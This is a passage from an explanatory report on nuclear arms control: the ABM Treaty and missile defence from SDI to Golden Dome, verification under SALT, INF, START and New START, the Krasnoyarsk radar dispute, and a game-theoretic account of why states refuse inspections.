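American domestic politics explains why the Pentagon changed its position, but not why Soviet leaders accepted the treaty. They may have agreed with Laird about American technology and wanted to stop a race they expected to lose. That would explain why they opposed the withdrawal clause, and why Russia refused to loosen the treaty in the 1990s. But a government that sincerely believed in mutual vulnerability would have done the same, so these actions don't show which motive they had.

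The Soviet record shows that a state can keep most of a bargain without accepting the theory behind it. The Soviet Union never built a nationwide missile defence, though the United States accused it of breaking the treaty with a radar near Krasnoyarsk. Someone judging a new deal may learn more by asking what each faction expects to gain than by asking whether the two governments agree about stability. A faction that sees the limit as a way to gain time will probably want to leave the deal once its technology is ready.

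### Star Wars and the two readings of the treaty

In March 1983 Reagan called for defences that would free people from depending on the threat of nuclear retaliation. The resulting research programme was the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), which critics called Star Wars. A Cold War paper published by the Nautilus Institute (2012) put its projected cost at $26 billion over the first six years and listed four kinds of space weapon under study: lasers, particle beams, missiles and electromagnetic "rail guns". Reagan first presented the shield as a possible replacement for nuclear deterrence, but his administration later described it as an imperfect defence that would strengthen deterrence.

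In his 1985 directive, Reagan repeatedly said that American defences "threaten no one", but warned that Soviet defences could blunt American retaliation, especially after a Soviet first strike had weakened American forces. The ABM Treaty was based on the same reasoning, but Reagan applied it only to Soviet defences. Soviet officials applied it to American ones, arguing that if SDI went ahead, they would have to build more missiles instead of cutting them, as an American official noted in the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*.

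The treaty let both sides do research, but the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) would eventually need tests in space. Article V banned developing, testing or deploying space-based ABM systems. Article II defined an ABM system as one that counters strategic missiles in flight, "currently consisting of" interceptors, launchers and radars. The two sides had also agreed to discuss limits on any future systems that used "other physical principles", such as lasers.

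On the narrow reading, the word "currently" only introduces a description of 1972 technology, so Article V covers every space-based missile defence, including lasers. On the broad reading, which the Reagan administration put forward in October 1985, Article V covers only systems made from the listed components. The United States could then develop and test lasers in space and would need to discuss limits only before deploying them. Maurer notes that the negotiating record was ambiguous. The administration said it would follow the narrow reading in practice but maintained that the broad one was legally correct.

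The dispute mattered because testing takes a long time. A country limited to laboratory research would still need years of trials after leaving the treaty, while a country that had finished its trials under the treaty would only have to build and launch the weapons. Soviet officials seem to have wanted the same limit as the narrow reading. According to another paper from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, they indicated in 1985 that they might accept basic SDI research if development and testing remained banned.

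SDI's supporters had a serious answer to the cost problem. The Heritage Foundation's *In the Key Battle of Comparative Costs, Strategic Defense Is a Winner* (1985) accepted that attack had probably been cheaper than defence in the 1960s, but argued that this was changing. A $3,000 personal computer could do the work of a mainframe that had cost $5 million twenty years earlier. Cheaper computing would help a shield tell warheads from decoys, while missiles were a mature technology with little room for improvement. Countermeasures would also be expensive. For example, missiles that burned out faster would be harder to hit in the boost phase, but would need more fuel and carry fewer warheads, so the Soviet Union would have to build more of them.

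Computing has become much cheaper since then, as the Heritage paper expected, but this has not solved the problem. Faster computers are of limited use if the sensors cannot tell a warhead from a decoy balloon. In 2026 the physicists Lamb and Grego reported in *Golden Dome Is Technologically and Financially Infeasible* that the United States had spent more than $500 billion on missile defence over about seventy years. No system has yet been shown to be able to intercept even one long-range missile or warhead under the conditions expected in a nuclear attack.

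Opponents of arms control inside the administration were counting on SDI to block a deal, but they could hardly object in public to Nitze's rule that a shield should work, survive and be worth its cost. No nationwide shield could meet that standard, so negotiators had more room to pursue deep cuts in missiles. Robert McFarlane, Reagan's national security adviser, called it "the greatest sting operation in history". When Reagan left office, the treaty was still in force and the space weapons were far from ready.

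### The end of the treaty

By the late 1990s, many of the officials and politicians who had seen the treaty as temporary thought missile defence technology was ready. The threat had also changed, as North Korea and other small states were developing missiles, and a modest defence system might stop a few of them. The Clinton administration tried to amend the treaty to allow such a system, but Russia refused.

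President George W. Bush gave notice of withdrawal on 13 December 2001, saying that the treaty kept the government from protecting Americans against attacks by terrorists or rogue states. The United States left six months later, after the notice period the treaty required. Workers broke ground on a missile defence site in Alaska within days, according to Atomic Archive's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972)*.

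The United States built up its missile defences slowly after leaving the treaty. Twenty-four years later, it has only 44 long-range interceptors, fewer than half the number the treaty had allowed at a single site. The government chose to build a small system, so the pace doesn't show how fast it could have built, but Russia had plenty of time to respond.

Russia responded mostly with new kinds of weapons. In 2018 President Vladimir Putin announced several delivery systems designed to get past missile defences, and presented them as a direct response to the American withdrawal from the treaty. Lamb and Grego (2026) argue in *The Golden Dome Proposal is Destabilizing and Dangerous* that the withdrawal gave both Russia and China a powerful incentive to develop such weapons. They say that rivals respond to what a defence might become as well as to what it can do now, so a shield can set off an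 arms race even if it doesn't work.

There is better evidence that the American withdrawal from the treaty prompted Russia's new weapons than that it prompted China's expansion of its arsenal. Putin gave the withdrawal as the reason, although a leader announcing new weapons has an interest in blaming someone else. China could have other reasons for expanding, including more accurate American missiles and its own growing ambitions. The withdrawal also did not immediately lead to larger arsenals. The United States and Russia kept reducing their deployed warheads and agreed to lower limits in New START.

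### Golden Dome

In January 2025 President Trump ordered a shield against every kind of missile attack from any adversary, including Russia and China. The plan, now called Golden Dome, goes far beyond what the ABM Treaty allowed. Trump expected it to be "fully operational before the end of my term", according to Michigan Public's *Trump's proposed 'Golden Dome' estimated to cost $1.2 trillion* (2026).

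The current schedule is longer and the first goal is smaller. General Michael Guetlein, who runs the programme, said in September 2026 that it would come in two stages. By 2028 it should combine existing systems to protect against an attack on American leaders or a strike by a state such as North Korea. The second stage, due in 2035, would use newer technology. The Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026) also reports that twelve contractors competing to build space-based interceptors have passed the first of four milestones with ground tests, and that flight tests begin in 2027.

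Guetlein puts the cost at $185 billion over ten years, but in May 2026 the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimated in *Potential Costs of a National Missile Defense System* that a system matching Trump's order would cost $1.2 trillion over twenty years. Guetlein says that outside analysts don't understand the design, but the Pentagon has refused to brief the CBO on it. The CBO therefore had to guess what the Pentagon intends to build, so the two estimates may be for different systems.

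Space-based interceptors account for about 60% of the CBO's total. *CBO Estimates Golden Dome at $1.2 Trillion, Space-Based Interceptors Biggest Cost* (2026) explains why they cost so much. They have to hit a missile within three to five minutes of launch, so they must orbit low and near their targets. But satellites in low orbits don't stay over one place, so most will be too far away when a missile takes off. They also last only about five years. The CBO estimated that it would take 7,800 satellites to engage ten missiles launched at almost the same time.

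That is 780 satellites for each missile. At $22 million apiece, they would cost about $17 billion, or $72 billion including twenty years of development and replacements. If the fleet has to grow in proportion to the number of missiles launched together, boost-phase defence would pass Nitze's rule only if one more missile cost the attacker more than $17 billion, which is far more than any missile costs. Newer missiles may be even harder to stop. *There's Not Enough Money in the World for Trump's Golden Dome* (Wilkins, 2026) cites an American Physical Society report that puts the requirement at 1,600 or more interceptors for each modern solid-fuelled missile.

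Even a limited attack could be too large for today's defences. Lamb and Grego describe several that planners have considered:

| Attack | Missiles | Warheads | Interceptors needed at four per warhead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accidental launch by Russia, China or North Korea | 1 | 5 to 10 | 20 to 40 |
| Limited strike by Russia or China to force a concession | 12 | 60 | 240 |
| Unauthorised launch by one Russian submarine | 16 | about 100 | about 400 |

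The last column uses the same 55% hit rate as before and assumes no decoys. On those assumptions, one accidental launch could use up nearly all of the 44 existing interceptors.

Golden Dome's defenders point to a growing threat, which Trump's order describes as having become "more intense and complex" over forty years as rivals have developed new delivery systems. Supporters of a smaller system also point out that a shield can be useful without stopping every missile. A rival might hope to frighten the United States into backing down with a dozen missiles. If a shield could stop those, the rival would have to give up the idea or launch a much larger attack, with a much greater risk of full retaliation.

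The first stage may be compatible with the reasoning behind the ABM Treaty. A defence that keeps leaders alive long enough to order retaliation makes a surprise attack less attractive, and the treaty allowed each side to defend its capital. But Russia and China also have to plan for 2035, because the sensors and command network built for the first stage could later support the larger shield, as inland radars could have done in the 1970s. Trump's order also calls for better ways to destroy missiles before launch, which brings back the combination of a first strike and a shield.

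A lack of funding may limit the programme before diplomacy does. Congress provided nearly $25 billion in 2025, and officials say they have committed all of it. For 2027 the Pentagon asked for only $398 million through the normal budget. It asked for another $17.1 billion through a special bill, which the Senate majority leader has indicated is unlikely to pass. DefenseScoop's *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues* (2026) reports that Senate appropriators want to add $9.4 billion to the normal budget and require an independent cost estimate. Guetlein warned in August that uncertainty over funding had put the programme at risk.

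## Verifying compliance: from SALT to New START

Satellites made it fairly easy to check the ABM Treaty's limits on large radars. Warheads matter more than radars in a nuclear war, but satellites can't count them because they sit inside a missile's nose cone. Washington and Moscow needed a new way of checking each new limit they agreed to between 1972 and 2011, first on silos and submarines, then on missiles able to carry several warheads, then on mobile missiles, and finally on the warheads actually on each missile.

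### SALT I: limiting what satellites could see

In the 1970s the Soviet Union refused to let inspectors in, so each side had to rely on its national technical means, the satellites, radars and other tools it could use without entering the other's territory. A satellite can photograph a silo, but counting the warheads on a missile requires an on-site inspection. The Heritage Foundation's *The Verification Issue* gives this as the reason the SALT agreements counted launchers.

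The two governments signed the SALT I Interim Agreement on offensive weapons in May 1972, alongside the ABM Treaty. For five years, the Interim Agreement barred both sides from starting to build new silos and capped the number of submarines each could have.

| | United States | Soviet Union |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed launchers for land-based long-range missiles | 1,054 | 1,618 |
| Missile launchers on submarines | 710 | 950 |
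| Modern missile submarines | 44 | 62 |

A country could reach its submarine ceilings only by scrapping an older launcher for each one it added. FAS's *Interim Agreement* (1972) gives no number for silos. According to FAS's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)*, the Soviet figure was an estimate that included silos still under construction.

The Soviet ceilings were higher, but the United States had more long-range bombers and was fitting its missiles with MIRVs. The agreement limited neither bombers nor warheads (Arms Control Association, *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)*). A country with 1,000 single-warhead missiles could replace them with three-warhead missiles and have 3,000 warheads without building new silos.

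It also left out mobile missiles. The United States wanted to ban them because they would be hard to count, and the Soviet Union refused. American negotiators could only announce that they would consider any deployment inconsistent with the agreement's objectives.

Each side promised not to interfere with the other's national technical means or deliberately hide things from them. But neither side had to change its normal construction practices, and SIPRI, a Swedish peace research institute, notes that states kept the right to block spying on matters unrelated to a treaty. The line between verification and such spying was sensitive because the same satellite does both.

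Disputes went to the Standing Consultative Commission, a private forum with one American and one Soviet delegation. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Briefing on SALT I Compliance* (1979) records several cases that arose under the Interim Agreement and the ABM Treaty.

| Complaint | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| The United States saw silos of an unfamiliar design at Soviet missile bases. | The Soviet Union said they were launch-control centres. American intelligence came to agree, and the United States closed the matter in early 1977. |
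| The United States suspected that the Soviet Union was testing an air-defence radar against missiles. | The Soviet Union denied it. The activity stopped a short time later. |
| The Soviet Union was late in dismantling 41 old launchers. | Soviet officials admitted it before the Americans could raise it. They agreed to send no more replacement submarines on sea trials until the work was done, and kept to this. |
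| The United States saw a large net over a silo at a Soviet test range. | The Soviet Union said the rules did not apply to it, but removed the net. |
| The Soviet Union objected to shelters over American silos. | The United States said they kept out the weather. It cut their size by almost half, and stopped using them in 1979. |

Robert Buchheim, the American commissioner, told the senators that privacy had made these exchanges unusually candid. It probably also helped that both governments wanted to keep the agreements and that a net or a shelter is easy to remove.

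The commission could not fix vague treaty language. The Interim Agreement banned converting silos for light missiles into silos for heavy ones, but the two sides had never agreed on what "heavy" meant. When the Soviet Union deployed the SS-19, a light missile large enough to worry the Americans, the United States complained but had to accept that this was not a violation. The two sides did not agree on a definition, based on weight, until SALT II.

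### SALT II: judging a missile by its tests

SALT II, signed in 1979, gave both sides equal limits. Each could have 2,400 long-range missile launchers and bombers, falling to 2,250 by the end of 1981. Within that total were three ceilings, one inside the other:

- 1,320 launchers for missiles with MIRVs and bombers with long-range cruise missiles
- 1,200 launchers for missiles with MIRVs
- 820 launchers for land-based missiles with MIRVs

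Satellites still could not show how many warheads a missile carried, but they and other sensors could detect missile tests, so the negotiators based a rule on tests. Once a country had tested a missile with MIRVs, every missile of that type counted as having them. If a launcher had held or fired such a missile, all launchers of its type counted as launchers of MIRVed missiles.

Suppose a country has 300 missiles of a type it has tested with MIRVs, and it puts a single warhead on 100 of them. All 300 count against the limit. The country gives up some of the MIRV capacity the limit allows, and in exchange its rival can check compliance without looking inside any missile. FAS's *Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* (1979) shows that the negotiators applied the same approach to whole areas, counting every silo around Derazhnya and Pervomaysk, two Soviet missile fields, as a MIRV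 silo.

SALT II banned the Soviet SS-16 to make other missiles easier to count. The SS-16 could reach the United States and seemed to share parts with the SS-20, a shorter-range missile that the treaty did not limit. According to FAS, the United States wanted the ban because the two missiles would have been very hard to tell apart once deployed.

The counting rule made test data more important. A missile on a test flight broadcasts measurements of its performance, called telemetry, which the other side can intercept. The signals show, for example, how many times the front of the missile manoeuvres to release a warhead. If the country running the test encrypts them, the other side may not learn how many warheads the missile can carry.

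As a compromise, SALT II let each side encrypt telemetry from its missile tests, except when this "impedes verification". The treaty did not list the data needed for verification, so in practice the country doing the test decided what it could encrypt. When the Reagan administration later accused the Soviet Union of encrypting too much, there was no agreed list to check the accusation against.

SALT II never entered into force. President Carter asked the Senate to delay its vote in January 1980, after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan. Both governments said they would observe the limits anyway. Reagan declared in 1984 and 1985 that the Soviet Union was breaking that commitment, and in May 1986 said the United States would no longer base its forces on SALT limits.

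### How much cheating matters

No inspector can promise to find every violation. In the 1970s American officials called a treaty "adequately" verifiable if they were highly confident of detecting a militarily significant violation in time to offset it. Reagan's officials thought this standard was too weak. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*, they wanted "effective" verification, which would also catch violations that had no military effect but might need a political response. They worried about the political cost if the Soviet Union were seen to break treaties at will.

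In practice the two standards were similar. When Paul Nitze defended a new treaty before the Senate in 1988, he promised "high confidence, not perfect confidence" that the Soviet Union could not secretly deploy a militarily meaningful force. Effective verification now usually means that a state can detect a militarily significant violation in time to respond.

Suppose two rivals keep all their missiles in silos, with one warhead per missile and an 80% chance that each warhead destroys the silo it targets. If both have 1,000 missiles and one side fires them all, 200 of the other side's missiles survive on average. An extra, hidden missile lets the attacker aim a second warhead at one silo, which cuts that silo's chance of surviving from 20% to 4%. Each hidden missile therefore destroys 0.16 more missiles on average, so the attacker needs 625 of them to halve the survivors to 100. If the limit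 is 50 missiles each, 10 survive, and about 31 hidden missiles are enough to halve that number.

How long these would take to build depends on factory capacity. The Soviet Union was deploying about 200 land-based missiles a year around 1970, while Russia was adding six or seven a year around 2010.

| Limit on each side | Hidden missiles needed to halve the survivors | Time at 200 a year | Time at 6.5 a year |
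| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 625 | 3 years | 96 years |
| 50 | 31 | 2 months | 5 years |

Suppose that a violation matters only if it at least halves the survivors, and that the other side would need two years to respond, perhaps by sending more missiles to sea. At Soviet-era production rates, a limit of 1,000 gives its inspectors about a year to find the secret missiles, but under a limit of 50 the cheater finishes long before the other side can respond. At Russia's more recent production rate, a limit of 50 still gives the inspectors nearly three years.

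These times apply if the cheater can hide everything its factories make. Submarines at sea would make both limits safer, because extra missiles don't help an attacker who can't find the submarines. Deep cuts are riskiest when the weapons are easy to hit and quick to build.

### The Krasnoyarsk radar

Finding a violation is only the start. In 1983 the United States accused the Soviet Union of breaking the ABM Treaty with a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia. This case was much clearer than most of the earlier American complaints, which *A History of the ABM Treaty in Russia* (2000) describes as falling into grey areas of the treaty.

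The treaty required the radar to stand on the edge of the country and face outwards. According to *Siberian Radar Facility Called Most Serious ABM Violation*, a news report in the CIA's archive, it was more than 450 miles from the nearest border and pointed north-east, across Soviet territory. The building was 479 feet long. Some experts thought that, with fast computers, the radar could direct interceptors against warheads heading for Soviet missile fields, and they feared that it was part of a nationwide defence.

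The Soviet government said the radar was for tracking objects in space, which the treaty allowed. Satellite photographs showed where it stood and which way it faced, but could not prove what it was for.

Soviet officials knew that the explanation was false. In a note dated 24 December 1986 and published by George Washington University, the official Vitaly Katayev wrote that the radar "indeed contradicts" the treaty because its antenna faced inland. He added that the Americans were disputing the numerous explanations about space they had heard.

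Moscow sought concessions in return for ending its violation. A Soviet list of bargaining options, also published by George Washington University, included stopping work on the radar if the United States did the same with its radars in Britain. As a last resort, the Soviet Union could dismantle the equipment if both sides agreed not to withdraw from the ABM Treaty for ten years. Soviet officials publicly made a very similar offer in July 1988, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin Offers to Dismantle Radar Facility*. The offer would have bound the United States to the treaty while Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative was under way.

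The United States would not make concessions to have a violation corrected. Later that summer, as the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Imperils ABM Pact, U.S. Says* reported, it declared that new nuclear arms agreements would be "impossible" until the radar was gone. It also threatened to call the radar a material breach, which would have given it legal grounds to leave the treaty.

Moscow tried to settle the dispute over the radar without admitting wrongdoing. The U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* records that Eduard Shevardnadze, the foreign minister, offered to make the site an international space centre. The government also handed the radar to the Soviet Academy of Sciences. An ambassador quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Academy Gets Disputed Radar Post* said the dispute had become a matter of "face", with the Americans determined to get an admission that the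 Russians were just as determined not to make.

The Soviet Union gave way in September 1989, when its leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, wrote to President George H. W. Bush that it would take the radar down without conditions. That month, according to Arms Control Wonk (2019), Shevardnadze told the American secretary of state that the radar was for early warning and that the Soviet Union had put it there for convenience and to save money. In October he told the Soviet parliament that the radar was "an open violation", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Admit Radar Station Violated Pact*. Demolition began in May 1990, according to the same newspaper's *Big Radar Station Being Dismantled* (1990).

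It took six years to get from accusation to admission, and more than six to start tearing down the radar. Better satellites would not have sped this up much, because the facts about the building were never really in dispute. The delay ended because Gorbachev wanted a treaty cutting long-range weapons and the radar was an obstacle to it. Shevardnadze defended the decision as "opening the way" to that treaty.

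The United States could safely wait because one radar cannot shoot anything down, and the Soviet Union would have had to build many interceptors before it had a nationwide shield. If a violation had given the Soviet Union a usable weapon within a few months, the United States would have had to respond while the two governments were still arguing about what it was.

### Letting inspectors in

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned a whole class of American and Soviet land-based missiles and was the first treaty to give each side extensive access to the other's missile sites. The two governments exchanged detailed data about the missiles and gave notice before moving or destroying them, and inspectors visited the bases to check this information.

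Each side also kept a permanent team outside one of the other's missile factories. The Americans watched a plant at Votkinsk, which had made SS-20s, and Soviet inspectors watched one in Magna, Utah, which had made motors for the Pershing II. DTRA, the Pentagon agency that ran the American side, says this monitoring ended in May 2001.

START I, signed in July 1991, extended these methods to long-range weapons. Its inspectors were expected to confirm each side's declarations and satellite observations, not to count the whole arsenal themselves. FAS's *START* (1991) lists twelve types of inspection and exhibition.

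| Inspection | How often | What the inspectors checked |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Baseline and new sites | Once at each site | That the weapons there matched the declaration |
| Data updates and suspect sites | Up to 15 a year | That the numbers were still right, and that listed factories were not doing secret work |
| Warheads | Up to 10 a year | That a missile carried no more warheads than the number declared for its type |
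| Former sites | Up to 3 a year | That closed bases had stayed closed |
| After exercises | When mobile missiles returned to base | That no extra missiles had come back with them |
| Closures and scrapping | As needed | That the other side had really shut a site, or destroyed or converted a weapon |
| Exhibitions | At the start, and for new types | Size, weight and other features, including which bombers could carry nuclear cruise missiles |

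START I also ended the dispute over telemetry. With a few exceptions, each side had to broadcast its test data unencrypted and then hand over the tapes and the information needed to interpret them.

All this made it possible to limit mobile missiles, which SALT I had left out. Each side could have up to 1,100 warheads on them. American inspectors lived beside the factory at Votkinsk, which by now assembled the mobile SS-25. A fence surrounded the plant, and every vehicle big enough to carry a missile had to leave through one gate, where the inspectors could weigh and measure it. Each missile had a serial number, which inspectors who arrived at short notice could check against the list. The Soviet Union, and later Russia, had to report when a missile moved to another base or went on exercise. Seven times a year, either side could ask the other to park its mobile launchers in the open for satellites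 to photograph. When a missile left service, its owner had to destroy it by an agreed procedure.

A determined government could still have hidden some missiles, but it would have needed a secret factory, or a way to get missiles past the gate, and then secret bases to keep them in. If it had used its ordinary bases, inspectors might have found a missile with the wrong number. START I also limited spare mobile missiles to 250, so that neither side could quickly add a large number to its force.

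The next agreement on long-range weapons to take effect, the Moscow Treaty of 2002, had no inspections or other verification measures. It required each side to have no more than 2,200 deployed strategic warheads on 31 December 2012, but it did not define which warheads counted, and each government declared its own number. Donald Rumsfeld, the American defence secretary, thought checks were unnecessary because both countries planned to make the cuts anyway. If he was right, the treaty itself did little to reduce either arsenal.

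### New START: counting the warheads

New START, in force from February 2011, limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers, deployed or not. Both sides had made the required cuts by February 2018, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2020).

New START's database gave the actual number of warheads on each missile, whereas earlier treaties had treated all missiles of one type as carrying the same number. Bombers were simply counted as one warhead each. Each side could make 18 short-notice inspections a year. Ten were "Type One" inspections, at bases with deployed weapons, and eight were "Type Two", at places such as storage depots, repair shops and test ranges.

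At a missile or submarine base, the inspectors picked one missile. The hosts opened its front end. They could cover the warheads to hide their design, but had to use a separate cover for each. The inspectors counted the covered objects and compared the total with the database.

Ten such checks a year are not many. If a country puts extra warheads on some of its missiles, and the inspectors choose missiles at random, these are their chances of finding at least one:

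| Share of missiles with extra warheads | Found within a year (10 checks) | Found within three years (30 checks) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2% | 18% | 45% |
| 5% | 40% | 79% |
| 20% | 89% | 99.9% |

The checks were least likely to catch small violations, which also mattered least. If a country with 500 missiles put three extra warheads on 25 of them, or 5%, it would add 75 warheads. That would put it about 5% over the limit, which would hardly affect the balance between two forces of this size. Doing the same on 100 missiles would add 300 warheads, and inspectors would probably find it within a year.

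New START's verification measures could not prevent a breakout with warheads from storage, because the treaty did not limit stored warheads. A country with room on its missiles could leave the treaty and load them. Straight Arrow News' *US-Russia treaty capping nuclear warheads lapses. What happens next?* gives total stockpiles of about 4,300 warheads for Russia and 3,700 for the United States.

In the 2010 Senate debate, critics of New START noted that START I had allowed 28 short-notice inspections a year. Supporters answered that a Type One inspection under the new treaty did the work of two START I inspections, and that there were fewer places to inspect. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation counted 35 Russian sites, compared with 70 in four countries under START I. It quoted Admiral Mullen, then the top American military officer, as saying there would be almost twice as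 many inspections per site. That is true only if each Type One visit counts as two inspections, because the number of visits allowed per site rose only from 0.4 a year to about 0.5.

The loss of the permanent team at Votkinsk was a more serious objection, because the Americans could no longer count new missiles themselves. Russia supplied the serial numbers and had only to give 48 hours' notice before a missile left the factory. The Obama administration replied that a country making six or seven missiles a year has few to hide, and that fifteen years of START I had already shown the Americans what Russia owned. New START also cut telemetry sharing to at most five test launches a year. It needed less telemetry because it did not use tests to decide how many warheads a missile counted as carrying.

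The system worked for about nine years. In the first eleven months, the United States made 16 inspections and Russia made 17. *New START expires*, on the Uzbek site buzb.uz, gives the only totals available for this report: more than 300 inspections and more than 25,000 notifications. The two countries were allowed 36 inspections a year between them, or 324 over nine years, so they seem to have used nearly their full allowance.

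### The end of New START

Both countries stopped inspections in March 2020 because of the Covid-19 pandemic and never resumed them. They still agreed in February 2021 to extend New START for five years. On 21 February 2023, a year into its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Russia suspended its participation. It said it would stay within the limits, but it stopped sending data. The United States responded by withholding its own.

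The State Department then had to judge Russian compliance from outside. FAS's *The Aftermath* reports its conclusion that Russia may have exceeded the warhead limit by a small number during parts of 2024. An excess that small would have little military significance, since 20 extra warheads would be little more than 1% of 1,550. But the United States would have had a much better idea of whether Russia had exceeded the limit if it had still had inspections and a current database.

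In September 2025 Russia offered to keep to the numerical limits for one more year, without verification. President Trump told a reporter that the offer sounded "like a good idea", but apparently never formally answered it. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. The Arms Control Association's *The End of New START and What's Next?* (2026) reports that Trump called that day for "a new, improved, and modernized Treaty" instead of an extension. Lewis and Stein's *(Just Like) New START is Over* (2026) mentions a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the two sides talked.

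Each government blames the other for the treaty's lapse. Marco Rubio, the American secretary of state, argued that Russia had made the treaty unworkable in 2023. He also said that a treaty between two countries was obsolete because China's stockpile had grown from the low 200s in 2020 to more than 600 warheads, according to RFE/RL. In July, Russia's envoy in Geneva told the state news agency that Washington had let the treaty lapse so that it could expand its forces quickly, as Sputnik's *New START Treaty Not Extended* (2026) reports.

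When the six months ran out in August, a source told the Russian newspaper Kommersant that there was no dialogue and that Moscow saw no point in making further proposals (*Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего*, 2026). By late September, the Kremlin's spokesman was saying that talks should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*). Russian state media reported that Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping agreed at a summit in Shenzhen in November that nuclear risks should be reduced (Blinova, 2026, *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization*).

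The United States and Russia can still count each other's silos and submarines from space, as they could in 1972. But neither can now send inspectors to count the warheads on the other's missiles, and their promise not to interfere with each other's satellites lapsed when New START expired.

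## Finding how much inspection rivals will accept

Inspectors who visit a missile base to count warheads may also learn how the base is guarded and where it is easiest to attack. A government may therefore refuse inspections even if it is keeping the treaty. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that this is the main reason rivals so rarely agree to limit their arms.

### Enough to catch cheating, but safe for the host

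The model has two states, which I'll call the inspector and the host. In each period, the inspector either offers the host a share of what they are disputing or takes an action that uses up resources, such as attacking or building up its arms. The host decides whether to admit inspections and whether to invest in a new weapon. If the investment succeeds, the host can demand a larger share from then on.

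Under an arms-control deal, the host gets a better offer in return for not arming. Inspections make it more likely that the inspector will catch a cheating host, but they may also teach the inspector how to fight the host more effectively. The deal therefore has to meet two requirements:

- **Transparency:** the chance of catching the host must be at least τ_min, the level at which cheating stops being worthwhile.
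- **Security:** that chance can be no higher than τ_max, the level above which the inspector has learned so much that it would rather attack or race than keep the deal.

If τ_min is greater than τ_max, no level of inspection satisfies both limits. When satellites and spies already provide τ_min, the two sides can sign an agreement without inspections.

This simplified example uses invented numbers. Peace is worth 100, which the two states split equally. Without a deal, each gets 30 and they waste the rest on arms or war. A host that cheats gets 80 if it succeeds and 20 if the inspector catches it. An attack is worth 30 to an inspector that has learned nothing from inspections, and more as the inspector learns more.

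| Chance of catching the host | Host's payoff from cheating | Inspector's payoff from attacking, if sites hold few other secrets | The same, if sites hold many |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 68 | 35 | 40 |
| 40% | 56 | 40 | 50 |
| 60% | 44 | 45 | 60 |
| 80% | 32 | 50 | 70 |
| 100% | 20 | 55 | 80 |

Each side gets 50 from the deal, so the host complies once the chance of catching it reaches 50%. If the sites hold few other secrets, the inspector stays peaceful as long as that chance is no higher than 80%, so anything from 50% to 80% works. If they hold many, the inspector prefers to attack once the chance exceeds 40%, so there is no deal. Splitting the 100 differently wouldn't help. At 70%, for example, the host would need 38 to stay honest and the inspector 65 to stay peaceful, which is 3 more than the 100 available. At 100%, the inspector would need 80, leaving the host 20, less than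 the 30 it gets without a deal.

Coe and Vaynman also find that if inspections revealed nothing except compliance, some deal would always be possible, however tempting the weapon. With perfect inspection, a state would see its rival arming and respond as it would have without a treaty, so the rival's cheating would leave it no worse off.

That result depends on the model's assumption that a host has only a small chance of getting its weapon in any one period, which normally gives the inspector time to react. If a secret project could jump straight to a decisive strategic advantage, even perfect inspection might give warning too late.

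The trade-off is worse for some limits than for others. Reactors and enrichment plants are large, few and slow to produce material for bombs, so inspectors can watch them without seeing much else. Turning that material into a weapon is a small job that a state could do at many military bases, and the tests look like ordinary explosives work, so inspectors would need access to all those bases. Closed societies also have more to lose from each visit, because outsiders know less about them.

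### Iraq, the interwar powers and the Cold War

Coe and Vaynman tested the theory in three settings that differ in period, weapons and type of state. The arms races in these settings account for about 40% of the world's military spending over the past two centuries, so the cases are important, but they are not a random sample. Coe and Vaynman also had to judge from documents how dangerous each government thought inspections were.

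The theory would have looked weaker if governments had signed a deal without inspections while believing that their own intelligence could not catch serious cheating, accepted inspections they considered dangerous, or turned down a deal whose inspections both sides thought adequate and safe.

After the 1991 Gulf War, the United States wanted proof that Iraq had given up nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. American intelligence had missed much of Iraq's nuclear programme before the war, so only very intrusive inspections would be enough. But such inspections could also reveal how Saddam Hussein was protected. The inspectors wanted to enter his palaces and question the Special Security Office, which both guarded him and hid weapons work. The CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams, and the United States was helping Iraqis who wanted to overthrow him.

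Almost all the obstruction took place at sites like these. A state hiding weapons would have blocked inspectors at the same places, but Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996. In captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discuss whether the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. Senior American officials mostly took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

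Between the world wars, Britain, the United States, Japan and others limited battleships without any inspections, because a battleship took years to build and spies could easily see one under construction. They could not agree on limits for armies or aircraft, because conscripts could quickly become soldiers and factories that made civilian aircraft could switch to bombers. Inspectors had managed to check such limits in Germany after its defeat, but Britain refused inspection for itself because its stocks of war material were dangerously low. If France had seen what the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard", it would have doubted Britain's promise to defend it.

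Jervis's theory suggests another explanation, that governments limited offensive weapons and kept defensive ones. According to the online appendix to *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, the documents offer little support for this. Each government tended to describe the weapons it relied on as defensive, and nobody agreed that battleships were purely offensive.

In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on missiles and bombers, with inspections. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials privately decided that they didn't want Soviet inspectors in their own factories either. By SALT I in 1972, the United States could count silos by satellite and no longer asked for inspections. Coe and Vaynman credit the satellites for the agreement. But the Soviet Union had a reason besides inspections to refuse the 1964 freeze, which would have left it with fewer weapons than the United States.

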